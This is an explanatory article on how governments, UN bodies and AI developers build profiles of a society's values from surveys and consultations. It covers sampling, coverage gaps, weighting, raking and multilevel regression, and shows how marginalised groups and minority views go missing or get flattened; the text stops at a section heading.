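# Turning Large-Scale Public Data into Profiles of a Society's Values, and Who Gets Misrepresented

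## What is a profile of a society's values, and what is it used for?

A value profile is a summary of what a population values, such as a ranking, a set of percentages or a text. Governments, United Nations bodies, charities and AI companies make these profiles from survey answers, votes, choices and interviews, sometimes from more than a million people, and use them to set goals, allocate money and write rules. A profile can be mostly accurate about a population as a whole and still be badly wrong about small groups, poor people, people who are hard to reach or people who don't fit the categories on the form.

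Computer scientists use the term "value inference" for building a profile of a society's values. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) describes it in three steps, taken from earlier work by Liscio and colleagues. Researchers identify the values that matter in a given context (for traffic planning, security but not tradition), estimate each person's value system, and then combine these systems into one. The paper formally defines a value as a way of assigning one number between −1 and 1 to doing something in a given context, and another to not doing it. After a traffic accident, for example, benevolence assigns 1 to helping and −1 to not helping. A value system is a set of values V with an order of preference among them, written ⟨V, ≽⟩. To combine value systems, a function takes n of them, one per citizen, and returns a single one.

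Combining many people's value systems into one can hide the values of some of those people. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) objects that a single value system can misrepresent a diverse society, and proposes grouping people into clusters with similar preferences. Governments seldom have rich enough data for either approach, as Abia Alonso and colleagues concede, and most profiles start from rougher data.

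### The raw materials

Stated values are what people report when asked directly. Pew Research Center's *Americans Especially Likely to View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026) asked adults in 25 countries whether nine behaviours were morally unacceptable, morally acceptable or not a moral issue. In Indonesia 89% called gambling morally unacceptable, as did 71% in Italy. The World Values Survey, a long-running academic project, collects similar answers. Such answers are easy to compare across countries, but respondents give up nothing by professing a value, so their answers show little about what they would sacrifice for it.

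A profile of a society's values can be built from the choices people make between options. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges which treatments the National Health Service should offer. Patients rate their problems on five levels in each of five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. To turn those ratings into one number, where 0 stands for dead and 1 for perfect health, NICE needs to know how bad the public thinks each problem is. For *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), researchers interviewed 1,200 people, 92% of them by video call, using the time trade-off method. In this method, a person who finds ten years in some state of health about as good as seven years in full health has given that state a value of 0.7. The researchers then fitted a model to the answers. NICE calls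 this model a value set, and it is a value profile in the form of numbers.

Some people will not trade one value against another. In 2018–19 the research organisation IDinsight asked 1,820 people on low incomes in Ghana and Kenya to choose between saving lives and handing out cash. According to IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power*, the answers moved GiveWell, a funder that directed $397 million in 2024, towards health charities, especially those that save young children. But a large share of respondents always chose to save more lives, however much cash was offered instead. Their answers show only that they value a life above the largest sum offered. IDinsight tried several remedies in Kenya and India in 2025, without much success. Many respondents explained their answers as a matter of moral duty, and for them the exchange rate that the method is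 meant to measure may not exist.

Development priorities are rankings of public needs. More than 1.5 million people from 195 countries took part in UN75, a consultation the United Nations ran for its 75th anniversary, according to UN News' *Citizens globally affirm belief in international cooperation* (2021). When asked about recovery from Covid-19, most respondents put better access to basic services first, according to an article from IISD, a sustainable development think tank. The UN's earlier MY World vote also asked the public to pick priorities. A ranking is easy to act on, but it doesn't show how much more people prioritize one item than the next.

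### From a population to a profile

The makers of a profile follow much the same steps whatever data they use. They define the population, reach some of its members, ask them something, weight the answers, combine them, summarise the result and pass it to someone who uses it.

The target population is everyone the profile is meant to describe, such as all adults in a country or all registered voters. This definition can itself exclude a group. For example, a profile of registered voters leaves out migrants who can't vote.

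Researchers can rarely ask everyone, so they ask a sample, a smaller group meant to represent the rest. In a probability sample, everyone on a list or in an area has a known chance of being chosen. Pollsters get one by dialling random telephone numbers or writing to random addresses. An opt-in sample is made up of people who chose to take part, for instance by clicking on a website invitation, and nobody knows what chance anyone had of being included. *Sampling Methods for Political Polling* (2022), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), warns that people who volunteer may differ from those who don't, and that refusals can bias a probability sample in the same way. Even so, when Pew Research Center checked American samples against government data on 28 variables, the average error of the opt-in samples was twice that of the probability samples.

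Either kind of sample can have a coverage gap, meaning people in the target population whom the method could not have reached. A web survey cannot reach people who have no internet, and the finished data don't show that they are missing. These people may also think differently from those who answer. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that teams the company funded to gather public views on AI had serious difficulty recruiting people with poor digital access, and that some teams found their online recruits leaned optimistic about AI.

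For a probability sample, statisticians can calculate a margin of error, which is how far chance in selecting people may have moved a result. At the usual 95% level of confidence, it is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of people who give a certain answer and n is the number asked. With 1,000 people and p at one half, the margin is about 3 percentage points, meaning that 95 out of 100 such surveys would report a figure within 3 points of the true one. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) gives a margin of 6.9 points for 200 Hispanic respondents within that sample. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have about 20 members in the sample, and the formula gives them a margin of about 22 points, which is too wide to reveal much about their views. Subgroup error is the gap between the reported and true figures for one group, and it can be large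 even when the error for the whole population is tiny. The margin of error does not apply to opt-in samples, and even for a probability sample it leaves out errors caused by refusals and bad questions.

The way a question is asked can change the answers a good deal. Keeter, in *Polling course overview*, a Pew Research Center primer, reports that in 1994 55% of Americans agreed that military strength was the best way to ensure peace, but only 36% chose that statement when pollsters offered it alongside one in favour of diplomacy. For a small group, the questionnaire may also leave out what its members care about. Wein (2026), in *Good evidence as a starting point for more democratic technology*, reports that Kenyan researchers tested Moral Foundations Theory, a well-known scheme of basic moral concerns, and found that it consistently left out one centred on community.

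Survey weighting means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches known facts about the population. Americans without a college degree answer polls less often than graduates, so pollsters give more weight to those who do answer. Unequal weights increase the margin of error. Statisticians express this loss as the effective sample size, which is the size of the simple random sample that would have the same margin of error. A weighted sample of 1,000 may have an effective size of only 600, which raises its margin of error from 3 points to 4. If a group is small, weighting can leave a few of its members representing thousands, and if no census counts the group, pollsters have no population figure to weight it to.

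The makers need an aggregation rule to combine the answers. This is a procedure, such as averaging or majority voting, that turns many people's preferences into one result. Under some common rules, a small group whose priorities differ from everyone else's has almost no effect on that result.

Language models increasingly do the summarising that people used to do. A language model is an AI system trained on text that produces text in reply to a prompt (the instruction or question that a user types in). The British government's tool Consult, for example, turns written answers into a list of topics. DSIT's *Consult*, from the department responsible for the tool, gives "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper" as possible topics for a consultation on food advertising. A concern that only a few people raise can be lost under a broad heading. A summary can also make a group's members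 seem more alike than they are, a fault called flattening. Some researchers go further and replace the people with synthetic respondents, which are language models prompted to answer a survey as a described person would.

In the last step, a decision-maker uses the profile and may apply the figure for the whole population to people whose own figure is quite different. Mistakes in earlier steps also carry over into later ones, since no weighting or summary can restore the answers of people nobody asked.

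### Marginalised groups and minority views

A profile can disadvantage both marginalised groups and people with minority views, and the two are easily confused. A marginalised group has little power, and pollsters and officials less often reach, count or heed its members. It need not be small. The UN Development Programme's *What Does It Mean to Leave No One Behind?* (2018) counts women and girls among those whom development disproportionately leaves behind, and it traces exclusion to discrimination, geography, bad governance, low socio-economic status and exposure to shocks such as conflict. A minority view is an opinion that few people hold, and those people may live comfortably.

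American opinion on taxes shows that holding a minority view is different from being marginalised. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans continue to favor raising taxes on corporations, higher-income households* reports that in early 2025, 58% of adults wanted higher taxes on household income above $400,000 and 19% wanted lower ones. Those who want lower taxes are in the minority but are not especially poor or powerless, as upper-income Republicans were less likely than lower-income Republicans to favour an increase. People on low incomes are marginalised by UNDP's account, but their views on this question were mostly similar to those of people with higher incomes.

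Better sampling helps a marginalised group that surveys have missed, but not the 19%, whom Pew counted properly and who are outnumbered. Whether the profile should still give their views some weight depends on the aggregation rule and on what the profile is for.

### Who makes value profiles, and why

When UN bodies set goals or advise those who do, they want evidence of what the world's people expect. UNDP ran a survey in 21 countries and 36 languages to inform its Human Development Report, and its *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) describes the results as representing 63% of the world's population. The UN also invites contributions through open calls. In early 2026, it used an online form to collect them for a report meant to guide a 2027 summit on its development goals, according to IISD's *UN Summarizes Stakeholder Inputs to GSDR 2027*.

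Governments build these profiles in large part because they have so many public responses to analyse. British departments run about 500 public consultations a year and spend an estimated £20 million analysing them, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. When a review of the water industry drew more than 50,000 responses, the AI tool Consult sorted them into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*.

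Cities may want a profile of their residents' values to correct for low turnout in public votes. Paris lets residents vote on part of its budget, and in 2023 about 6.5% of them did. Low turnout in such votes tends to favour wealthier citizens, so Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest considering a profile of the whole city's values alongside the ballots. This only works if the profile includes people who didn't vote.

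To align a model, AI developers need an account of how it ought to behave, and many are uneasy about writing that account alone. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a way to turn a public's preferences into written principles for training a language model. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to each of a series of prompts. The company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found agreement about 80% of the time. Participants had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

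### Describing values and deciding what to do

A value profile describes what people value, and that description can be right or wrong. Even an accurate profile cannot by itself establish what a government or company ought to do, since David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone applies here too.

NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) estimates the effects of its new value set, which scores health by the general public's preferences. The cost of gaining one year of life in full health rises by a median of 59% for medicines that ease conditions other than cancer without lengthening life, such as treatments for migraine and psoriasis. NICE accepts that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, but argues that the new numbers reflect the public's present preferences more accurately than data from the early 1990s. *NICE has updated how it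 values quality of life*, from the drug industry's trade body, ABPI, reports that NICE confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt them. Greater accuracy is a good reason to prefer the new numbers as a description, but it does not show that the general public's preferences, rather than those of people who live with a condition, should set the scale. NICE also adds a judgement about fairness to the scale by multiplying the measured benefit by 1.2 or 1.7 for severe conditions.

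Even a profile with no errors would not settle what a government should do. In Pew's 25-country survey, 96% of Nigerians called homosexuality morally unacceptable, according to Religion Unplugged's *Most Americans Think Their Fellow Citizens Are ‘Morally Bad’*. That figure, even if exact, does not determine how the state should treat gay Nigerians. The idea that the majority's values should decide in a democracy is a principle about who should rule, which the survey did not supply. Another survey could measure how many people accept that principle, but not whether it should bind those who disagree. A profile can largely settle a decision that involves little beyond what people want, such as choosing between a playground and a flower bed, but it settles less the more a decision affects someone's rights or safety.

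People who commission profiles tend to treat them as one input to a decision, even if they don't say so. Wein, who argues for far more research into citizens' moral preferences, calls such evidence "only one part of the political solution". OpenAI adopted some of the changes that its participants' rankings supported, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. The participants had judged single replies, but OpenAI's reviewers also had to consider dangers that no single reply reveals, such as mass political persuasion.

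## Who is missing from the surveys?

Many comparisons of values between countries draw on the World Values Survey, which Ronald Inglehart of the University of Michigan and his colleagues founded in 1981 as an outgrowth of the European Values Study. Researchers also use it more often than any other survey to check whether language models share people's values, according to *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026). About every five years, national teams give a common questionnaire to a sample of adults in their own countries. Seven of these rounds, known as waves, are complete. The eighth began in January 2024, and the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* gives 2026 as its planned end.

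Researchers can merge the two projects' data into a single file, the Integrated Values Surveys. The European Values Study's *Integrated Values Surveys (IVS) 1981-2022* reports 666,907 respondents from 466 national surveys in 118 countries and territories. The total is large, but the surveys average only about 1,430 respondents each. The file also leaves out any question that appeared in just one wave.

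The World Values Survey's target population is everyone aged 18 or over who has lived in a private household in the country for at least six months, whatever their citizenship or language. In its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, it asked for an effective sample size of 1,000 in countries with fewer than 2 million people, 1,200 in larger ones and 1,500 in very large or diverse ones such as China and Brazil. Most interviews took place face to face.

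The World Values Survey's *Wave 7* report on Myanmar describes how its researchers found respondents. In early 2020, they randomly selected 37 townships, with more populous ones more likely to be chosen, and then 100 urban wards and villages within them. In each place, interviewers started from an assigned landmark, such as the school or a pagoda, visited every third house, and used a random grid to choose one adult there. They did 12 interviews in each place, for a total of 1,200.

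### Does it represent 95% of the world?

The World Values Survey describes itself as covering "almost 120 societies or nearly 95% of the world's population". Others repeat the claim with different figures. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), who train language models on the survey's answers, put the share at over 94.5% in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*. The University of Michigan's funding proposal, *U.S. participation in the 8th wave of the World Values Survey*, puts it at more than 90%, from 90 countries.

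The World Values Survey describes the figure more carefully in its fifth-wave documentation, which refers to surveys in almost 100 countries "which contain almost 90 percent of the world's population". This means that once a thousand or so residents of a country have answered, the figure counts its whole population, including children, prisoners and people in regions where no interviewer went.

The 90% figure also includes every country surveyed in any wave since 1981, even those that haven't taken part for decades. The 2022 release of the seventh wave lists 64 countries and territories. It leaves out India, which has more than a sixth of the world's people, and includes only eight of Africa's 54 countries. That release alone doesn't cover 90% of humanity, even if each country's whole population is counted.

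The rules also allow gaps within a country. According to the Indonesian pages of the World Values Survey, samples for the eighth wave must cover at least 95% of the national population, and teams may, for practical reasons, drop regions that hold less than 1–3% of it. Because minorities often live together in particular regions, a survey can meet this requirement and still leave out an entire people.

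### How people go missing

The largest gap comes from limiting surveys to people in private households, which excludes people who sleep on the street or live in institutions. Household surveys usually miss nomads too. In Russia, the World Values Survey left out prisons, hospitals, military settlements and boarding houses. The European Social Survey, which Wightman and colleagues used as an alternative, has the same restriction. *How much does the absence of the 'hidden population'*, on smoking in Britain, lists the people such surveys miss there: residents of care homes, long-stay patients, prisoners, people in homeless hostels, immigration detainees and students in halls of residence. Many of the people missed are poor or powerless, but not all. *Who counts in poverty research?* finds the same exclusion in the income surveys of rich countries, and objects that social scientists routinely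 generalise from them to the whole public.

Surveys also leave out people in dangerous or distant places. The Myanmar team excluded Rakhine, Kachin, Chin and Kayah states, which held 9% of the population, or about 3 million adults. According to its report, the team did this partly because of conflict and partly because some of these states were small enough to skip without much effect on national coverage, which saved time and money. The team had originally planned to include Rakhine but replaced it with a different region because of fighting between the army and a local armed group. In South Korea, the World Values Survey omitted Jeju Island because, by its account, under 1% of the population lived there. In Lebanon, it worked from a list of 810,000 of the country's 877,000 households, with gaps in the southern suburbs of Beirut and a former security zone in the south.

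The eighth-wave sample in Indonesia has 2,306 people from 18 provinces, and none from Papua, Maluku or Aceh. If a team picks provinces at random, the chosen ones can fairly represent the rest in a national average, but their responses don't show what Papuans think.

Language is a less visible barrier. The World Values Survey aims to include people "regardless of their nationality, citizenship or language", yet it requires a translation only into languages that at least 15% of the country speaks. In Myanmar the team translated the questionnaire only into Burmese and used it even in Shan State, where many people speak other languages. Many of them will know some Burmese, so the rule doesn't exclude them all, but it favours those with more schooling or more contact with the majority. The sixth round of Afrobarometer, a survey of political attitudes in Africa, openly limited its sample to citizens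 who could complete the interview in the national language or a local language with a translation, according to survey guidelines from the University of Michigan.

The way a survey contacts people also affects who is missing. In the seventh wave, Canada and the Netherlands collected their answers online, which made people without internet access less likely to be included. New Zealand's team posted questionnaires to people on the electoral roll. The World Values Survey notes that the law requires citizens and permanent residents to be on the roll. It omits temporary migrants and people who have failed to register.

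Surveys also miss people whom an interviewer reaches but who refuse to take part. In Myanmar, when someone refused, the interviewer moved on to a replacement household further along the route. This keeps the sample at 1,200 but conceals the loss of those who refused. The rules of the fifth wave had forbidden replacements in countries with a full probability design, for good reason. People who refuse may distrust officials, and people who distrust officials may well hold different values from people who don't, above all on questions about government. The Myanmar team also deleted some questions as too sensitive, so the survey has no answers to those questions from anyone there.

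### When does an absence change the result?

How far a coverage gap distorts a national figure depends on how many people are missing and how different their answers would have been:

error = m × (c − d)

Here m is the missing share of the population, c is the percentage giving some answer among people the survey could reach, and d is the percentage among those it couldn't. Suppose the excluded 9% in Myanmar differed from everyone else by 40 percentage points on some question. The national figure would be off by 3.6 points, more than the 2.83-point maximum margin of error the team reported. If the missing group were only 1% of the population, the same difference would shift the national figure by 0.4 points, and nobody would notice. In both cases, anyone who applied the national figure to the missing group would be wrong by 40 points.

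This is why a survey can omit people and still get its averages about right. *Who is missed in a community-based survey* reports a test of this in two districts of Zambia in 2022, where researchers went back to find households missing from the list for an earlier health survey. These households were smaller and less wealthy than those on the list, and their adults more often did low-skilled work. But including them in a simulated survey did not significantly change the results for measles vaccination or for where people seek care.

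The Zambian result is reassuring for averages of that kind, but it is harder to extend to values. Values often vary by religion, ethnicity and region, and the people excluded in Myanmar differed from the rest of the population in just those ways.

### The missing millions

In *Missing Millions and Measuring Progress towards the Millennium Development Goals*, Carr-Hill (2012) tried to estimate how many people household surveys miss worldwide and named six groups. Surveys leave out three by design: homeless people, people in institutions (including refugee camps), and mobile or nomadic people. In practice, they also tend to under-represent people in unstable or shared households, people in urban slums, and people in insecure areas.

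Carr-Hill found a world total for each group and then estimated how much of it was missing. The totals included about 20 million hospital beds, 9.8 million prisoners, 92 million soldiers and reservists, 36.5 million refugees, internally displaced and stateless people, 217.5 million nomads and herders, and over a billion slum dwellers. Carr-Hill treated all the patients and prisoners as missing, took two-thirds of the military to be poor, allowed for as many unofficial refugees as official ones, and assumed that 10–20% of nomads and slum dwellers go uncounted. This gave between 171 and 322 million missing poor people. Carr-Hill settled on 300–350 million to allow for people in unstable households and insecure areas, whose numbers nobody knew. That was about 5% of the world's population, or nearly a quarter of the poorest fifth if all of them belonged to it.

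The total is very sensitive to the assumptions. The 10–20% range rests partly on informal conversations with census officials, and using the top of the range rather than the bottom adds 100 million people among slum dwellers alone. Earlier estimates of the number of nomads ranged from 22.7 million in the 1980s to almost ten times that. *Missing Millions and Measuring Development Progress* (Carr-Hill, 2013) put the total at 250 million. By 2015 the figure in circulation was 350 million, from a report by the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, described in *'Missing millions' could impair SDG monitoring efforts* (2015). It seems safe to say that surveys omit hundreds of millions of people, but the exact figures are not very reliable.

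Nobody appears to have redone the global calculation since, but newer evidence covers parts of it. More than 82 million people were displaced within their own countries at the end of 2025, according to Down To Earth's *Over 82 million people displaced within their own countries in 2025*, over twice Carr-Hill's figure for refugees, internally displaced people and stateless people combined. The Joint Data Center's *Statistical Inclusion of Forcibly Displaced* says that national surveys often exclude forcibly displaced people or fail to identify them, but that some statistical offices have begun to include them. It counts 102 pledges by governments and others to do so.

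Survey teams usually draw their samples from census lists, so people missed by a census are likely to be missed by surveys too, and censuses have become less complete. *Disappearing people*, by Espey, Tatem and Thomson, reports that countries with 93% of the world's population held a census and published it in the 2010 round. In the 2020 round, countries with 85% held one, and by July 2024 countries with about a quarter of the world's population had yet to publish. South Africa's 2022 census may have missed up to 31% of the population, and the 2020 US census missed about 5% of Latinos. According to a UN estimate, one in three people in Africa goes uncounted.

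None of these numbers can simply replace Carr-Hill's. The African estimate includes countries that held no new census, where a survey team could still work from an older one. The independent surveys that might fill the gap are also at risk. In February 2025 the American government ended the Demographic and Health Surveys, which had covered 90 countries over four decades.

A 2025 study found that population maps systematically under-represent rural people. In a note of November 2026, quoted in Aalto University's *Significant proportion of world's rural population missing from global estimates*, the researchers say that the study gives no figure for the world total, since people whom a map puts in the wrong place may still have been counted. WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation*, from the makers of one of those maps, makes the same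 distinction. A survey team that uses such a map to choose where to send interviewers could still miss a misplaced village.

### Two quicker ways to ask the world

Face-to-face interviews are slow and expensive, and many global polls use the internet or the telephone instead. In 2021 the polling company Ipsos asked 19,585 people in 28 countries to each rank eight of the UN's development goals online. *Global public ranks ending hunger and poverty and ensuring healthy lives* reports "a remarkable consensus among citizens from all regions of the world", with ending hunger in first place.

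In the notes at the end, however, Ipsos considers only 16 of the national samples representative of adults under 75. In the other 12 countries, which include China, India, Brazil and South Africa, respondents are more urban, more educated or more affluent than the population. Ipsos advises treating those results as the views of the more "connected" part of society. Weighting each sample to match census data evidently did not remove these differences. South Africa was the only African country in the poll. The people most at risk of hunger are among the least likely to join an online panel. They might well have ranked hunger first too, but the poll is poor evidence that they would.

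For UNDP's 2025 survey on AI, UNDP and the survey firm GeoPoll interviewed people by phone in 19 countries and used web questionnaires in Germany and the United States from November 2024 to January 2025. UNDP's *A matter of choice* lists between 1,000 and 1,034 respondents per country, 21,214 in all. Phone interviews reach people whom a web panel can't, including people who can't read, but they still miss anyone without a phone.

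UNDP's figure for this survey, 63% of the world's population, has the same weakness as the 95% figure. It roughly equals the combined population of the 21 countries, including infants. The survey used 36 languages, more than most global polls use, though India's constitution alone recognises 22. Similar sample sizes also give small countries far more detail relative to their population. The Comoros, with under a million people, contributed 1,002 respondents, while India, with over 1.4 billion, contributed 1,030, so each Indian respondent represents well over a million people.

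### Present but invisible

A group can be in the sample and still be missing from the results because too few of its members were interviewed to estimate their views. A sample of 1,000 will include about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, though chance alone will commonly produce anywhere from four to sixteen. If five of ten members approve of something, the margin of error is about 31 points, so the true share in the group could be anywhere between roughly 19% and 81%. An ordinary national sample would need 10,000 interviews to include about 100 members, which would reduce the margin to about 10 points.

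The problem is worse if the group's members live together. If they all live in their own villages and the survey visits 100 places at random, much as in Myanmar, the chance that none of those places belongs to the group is 0.99^100, or 37%. If one does, the survey interviews twelve of the group's members, all neighbours.

A group that makes up 1% of the population will have about ten members in a survey of 1,000 people. Survey organisations usually don't publish separate results for so few people, because the figures would be mostly noise and readers might be able to identify the respondents. The ten members still count in the national percentages, but together they can move a result by at most one percentage point. Pooling several waves helps a little. In a country that took part in all seven waves of the World Values Survey with 1,200 people each time, a 1% group would have about 84 respondents,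 spread over some forty years in which the group's values may have changed.

Even this is possible only if the data record who belongs to the group. New Zealand's electoral roll has a marker for Māori, so researchers there can tell how many Māori they invited. Without such a marker, researchers can't pick out a group's members from the other respondents. The table that describes the Indonesian sample has columns for women and men, and eight of the 2,306 respondents appear in neither, without explanation. They may have skipped the question, or neither answer may have fitted. The usual remedy for small numbers is to interview extra members of the group, but researchers can't do that until they have a way to identify them.

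## Can weighting repair an unrepresentative sample?

Survey weighting works well when the few members of a group who answered resemble those who didn't, and it can do harm when they don't. The simplest method is post-stratification. A pollster divides the population into cells that don't overlap, such as women under 30, finds each cell's share of the population in a census, and gives everyone in the cell the same weight:

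weight = cell's share of the population ÷ cell's share of the sample

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population but only 20 of 1,000 respondents, or 2%. Each of those 20 gets a weight of 5. The other 980 respondents are 98% of the sample but 90% of the population, so each of them gets a weight of about 0.92. If 80% of the group and 40% of everyone else support some policy, the true national figure is 44%. The unweighted estimate would be 40.8%, and weighting corrects it to 44%.

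### What the weights cost

Twenty people now supply a tenth of the national result, and if one of them changes their answer, the result moves by half a percentage point. Pollsters usually measure the loss of precision with a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish, which Q Research Software's *Kish's Effective Sample Size Formula* gives as:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

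In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to about 1,327, with 20 × 25 = 500 from the group and about 827 from everyone else. Dividing 1,000² by 1,327 gives an effective sample size of about 754, so the margin of error rises from 3.1 points to 3.6. Kish's formula doesn't suit every survey. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* explains that Kish derived it for weights that vary for reasons other than statistical efficiency. It notes that some surveys, such as those of businesses in very different industries, use unequal weights because they improve accuracy.

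Weighting doesn't change the estimate for the group itself. Its 20 members all have the same weight, so the weights cancel out, and the margin of error is still about 22 points. This is easy to miss when a pollster reports that a sample "matches the census". The match is in how much the group counts towards the total, and it doesn't make the estimate of the group's views any more accurate.

Extra interviews do help. With 180 more of the group's members, the example would have 200, and the group's margin of error would fall to about 7 points. Each member would then have a weight of about 0.6, and the effective sample size of the whole survey would rise to about 1,140. *Methodology* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pew Research Center interviewed extra Asian Americans in a February 2026 survey, then weighted them back down to their true share of the population.

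Pew also trims its weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles so that no respondent has an extreme weight. This makes the national estimates more precise, but the largest weights tend to belong to people from groups with the lowest response rates, so trimming can leave those groups slightly underrepresented. Even after trimming, the survey's 5,119 respondents gave a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, about the same as a simple random sample of 3,750 would give.

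### Raking

Post-stratification is difficult with many traits at once. Adjusting for age, sex, education, ethnicity and region together requires hundreds of cells, and in a sample of 1,000 many of them will be empty. Weighting can't fix an empty cell because it contains no answers to multiply. Official statistics may also give totals for each trait but not for the combinations that post-stratification needs.

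Raking needs only the separate totals, and adjusts the sample to each in turn until it matches them all. Suppose half the population are men and 40% are graduates, and 1,000 respondents consist of 300 graduate men, 300 graduate women, 100 non-graduate men and 300 non-graduate women. The pollster first weights by education, so that graduates count for 400 people instead of 600. Men are now 35% of the weighted sample. Weighting by sex raises them to 50% but also raises graduates to 44%. A second adjustment for education brings graduates back to 40% and leaves men at 49%. After a few more rounds, both totals are right.

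The combinations may still be wrong. In this example, raking ends with non-graduate men at about 24% of the weighted sample. If their true share is 30%, pollsters could not detect the error from the raking, because the totals for sex and education would be the same. The polling company YouGov warns that raking works for small imbalances but can be a disaster when the traits are correlated and the sample is far out of balance. People who belong to two under-represented groups at once, such as poor members of an ethnic minority, are most at risk of being given the wrong weight. Pollsters can reduce the problem by raking to some combinations, such as education within each ethnic group, if official figures for them exist.

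Matching and propensity weighting are also common with opt-in samples. In matching, the pollster starts from a representative set of people and picks the most similar volunteer for each. In propensity weighting, a model estimates how likely each kind of person is to turn up in the sample, and unlikely respondents count for more. Pew Research Center compared both with raking on more than 30,000 opt-in interviews from 2016 and found that the choice of method generally matters less than the choice of traits to adjust for. In an earlier Pew comparison of nine opt-in samples, the one with the lowest average bias came from a company that adjusted for internet use, voter registration, party and ideology as well as basic demographics. Pollsters who choose different methods or traits can get different results from the same answers.

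### Multilevel regression and the Xbox election

Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, allows thousands of cells even when most of them hold few respondents or none. A statistical model first estimates the answer in every cell, using all the respondents and not just those in that cell. The pollster then adds the cells up by their share of the population:

estimate = Σ(Nⱼ × ŷⱼ) ÷ ΣNⱼ

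Here Nⱼ is the number of people in cell j and ŷⱼ is the model's estimate for that cell. To get a figure for one group, the pollster adds up only that group's cells.

To estimate a group's views, the model also uses the answers of similar people, which is called "borrowing strength." In a simplified version, the estimate averages the group members' answers with the model's prediction for them, which is based on everyone else's answers. The members' own answers get a share of n ÷ (n + k), where n is the number of members who responded and k is larger when groups tend to differ little from the predictions. If groups typically differ from the predictions by about 10 points, k is about 25 for a yes-or-no question. The answers of 20 respondents would then get a share of 20 ÷ 45, or 44%. If 70% of them say yes and the model predicts 50%, the estimate is about 59%.

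On average, this is more accurate than using the 20 answers alone, because small samples often produce extreme figures by chance. But it makes a group whose values really are unusual look more like everyone else than it is, and the effect is stronger when fewer of its members answer. That is a weakness in a method meant to find out what small groups value, though it is hard to see how any method could do much better with 20 answers.

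MRP can work very well with enough answers. *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, by Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, describes a poll that ran on the Xbox gaming platform for the 45 days before the 2012 American presidential election. It collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for the Republican, Mitt Romney, but he lost.

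The researchers sorted respondents by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. This made 176,256 cells, which averaged fewer than two respondents each. They estimated each cell's size from exit polls of 101,638 voters in the previous election, so the method could have worked in real time. On the day before the vote, their estimate of Barack Obama's share was within 0.6 points of the result. Across the 50 states and the District of Columbia, the average error was 2.5 points.

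The estimates for groups were good too. The Xbox figures differed from the 2012 exit poll by a median of 1.5 points for groups defined by one trait and 2.4 points for those defined by two. For women aged 65 and over, who are surely among the rarest users of a gaming console, the Xbox estimate of Obama's support was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the exit poll. The largest gaps were in small groups such as liberal Republicans, for whom the exit poll is less reliable. Konitzer, Corbett-Davies and Rothschild (2017), in *Non-Representative Surveys*, used the same approach on a poll of mobile phone users in the 2016 election and found it at least as accurate as averages of traditional polls.

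So a very skewed sample can give the right answer, but it is less clear how well this works for values. Party, ideology and past vote strongly predict how an American will vote, and exit polls show how common each combination is. Few questions about values have predictors that strong, and many countries have no population counts for anything similar. The Xbox sample was also so large that the 7% who were women numbered about 24,000, while 7% of an ordinary survey of 1,000 people is 70.

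The study also had only four categories for race: white, Black, Hispanic and other. Native Americans and Asian Americans were both counted as "other", which the researchers left out of their comparison of two-trait groups because the Xbox and exit-poll data did not define it consistently. The results therefore give no evidence that the method works for either group.

### When the people who answer are different

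All these methods assume that, within each cell, people who answered resemble people who didn't. This assumption failed in the Xbox data. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) found that support for the candidates seemed to swing during the campaign when they adjusted for demographics alone, but most of the movement disappeared when they also adjusted for party. Democrats and Republicans had become more or less willing to answer at different times, while few people had changed their minds. Cells defined by age, sex and race could not capture these shifts in who answered.

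For a marginalised group, the difference may be larger and harder to detect. Suppose that half the group in the first example speaks the majority language well, and that only this half answers. Among them, 70% support a policy, compared with 30% of the other half. True support is therefore 50% in the group, and suppose it is also 50% among everyone else. The survey's estimate for the group is 70%. The national estimate is 50.4% without weights and 52% when each respondent from the group has a weight of 5. Weighting moves the national estimate further from the true 50% and leaves the group's estimate 20 points too high.

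Researchscape, a market research firm, notes that the Hispanic Americans who answer surveys in English are mostly acculturated, and may differ significantly from those who are not. If a pollster weights only by ethnicity, the answers of acculturated Hispanic Americans are used to represent the rest. Pew Research Center interviews in Spanish as well, and weights Hispanic and Asian Americans by whether they were born in the United States, which divides each ethnic group into more similar parts. But a pollster can only do this for traits that the survey asks about and official statistics count. Two studies that Pew reviewed found that demographic weighting of opt-in samples often reduced bias only minimally, and sometimes increased it.

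Random samples also depend on the assumption, because so few people take part. The response rate for Pew's February 2026 survey was 3%, counting everyone who declined to join its panel or later dropped out. Weighting must make these few people represent the other 97%. It can do little to correct for the absence of people in prisons and care homes, because the population figures Pew adjusts to also leave them out.

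### Pew's test of six samples

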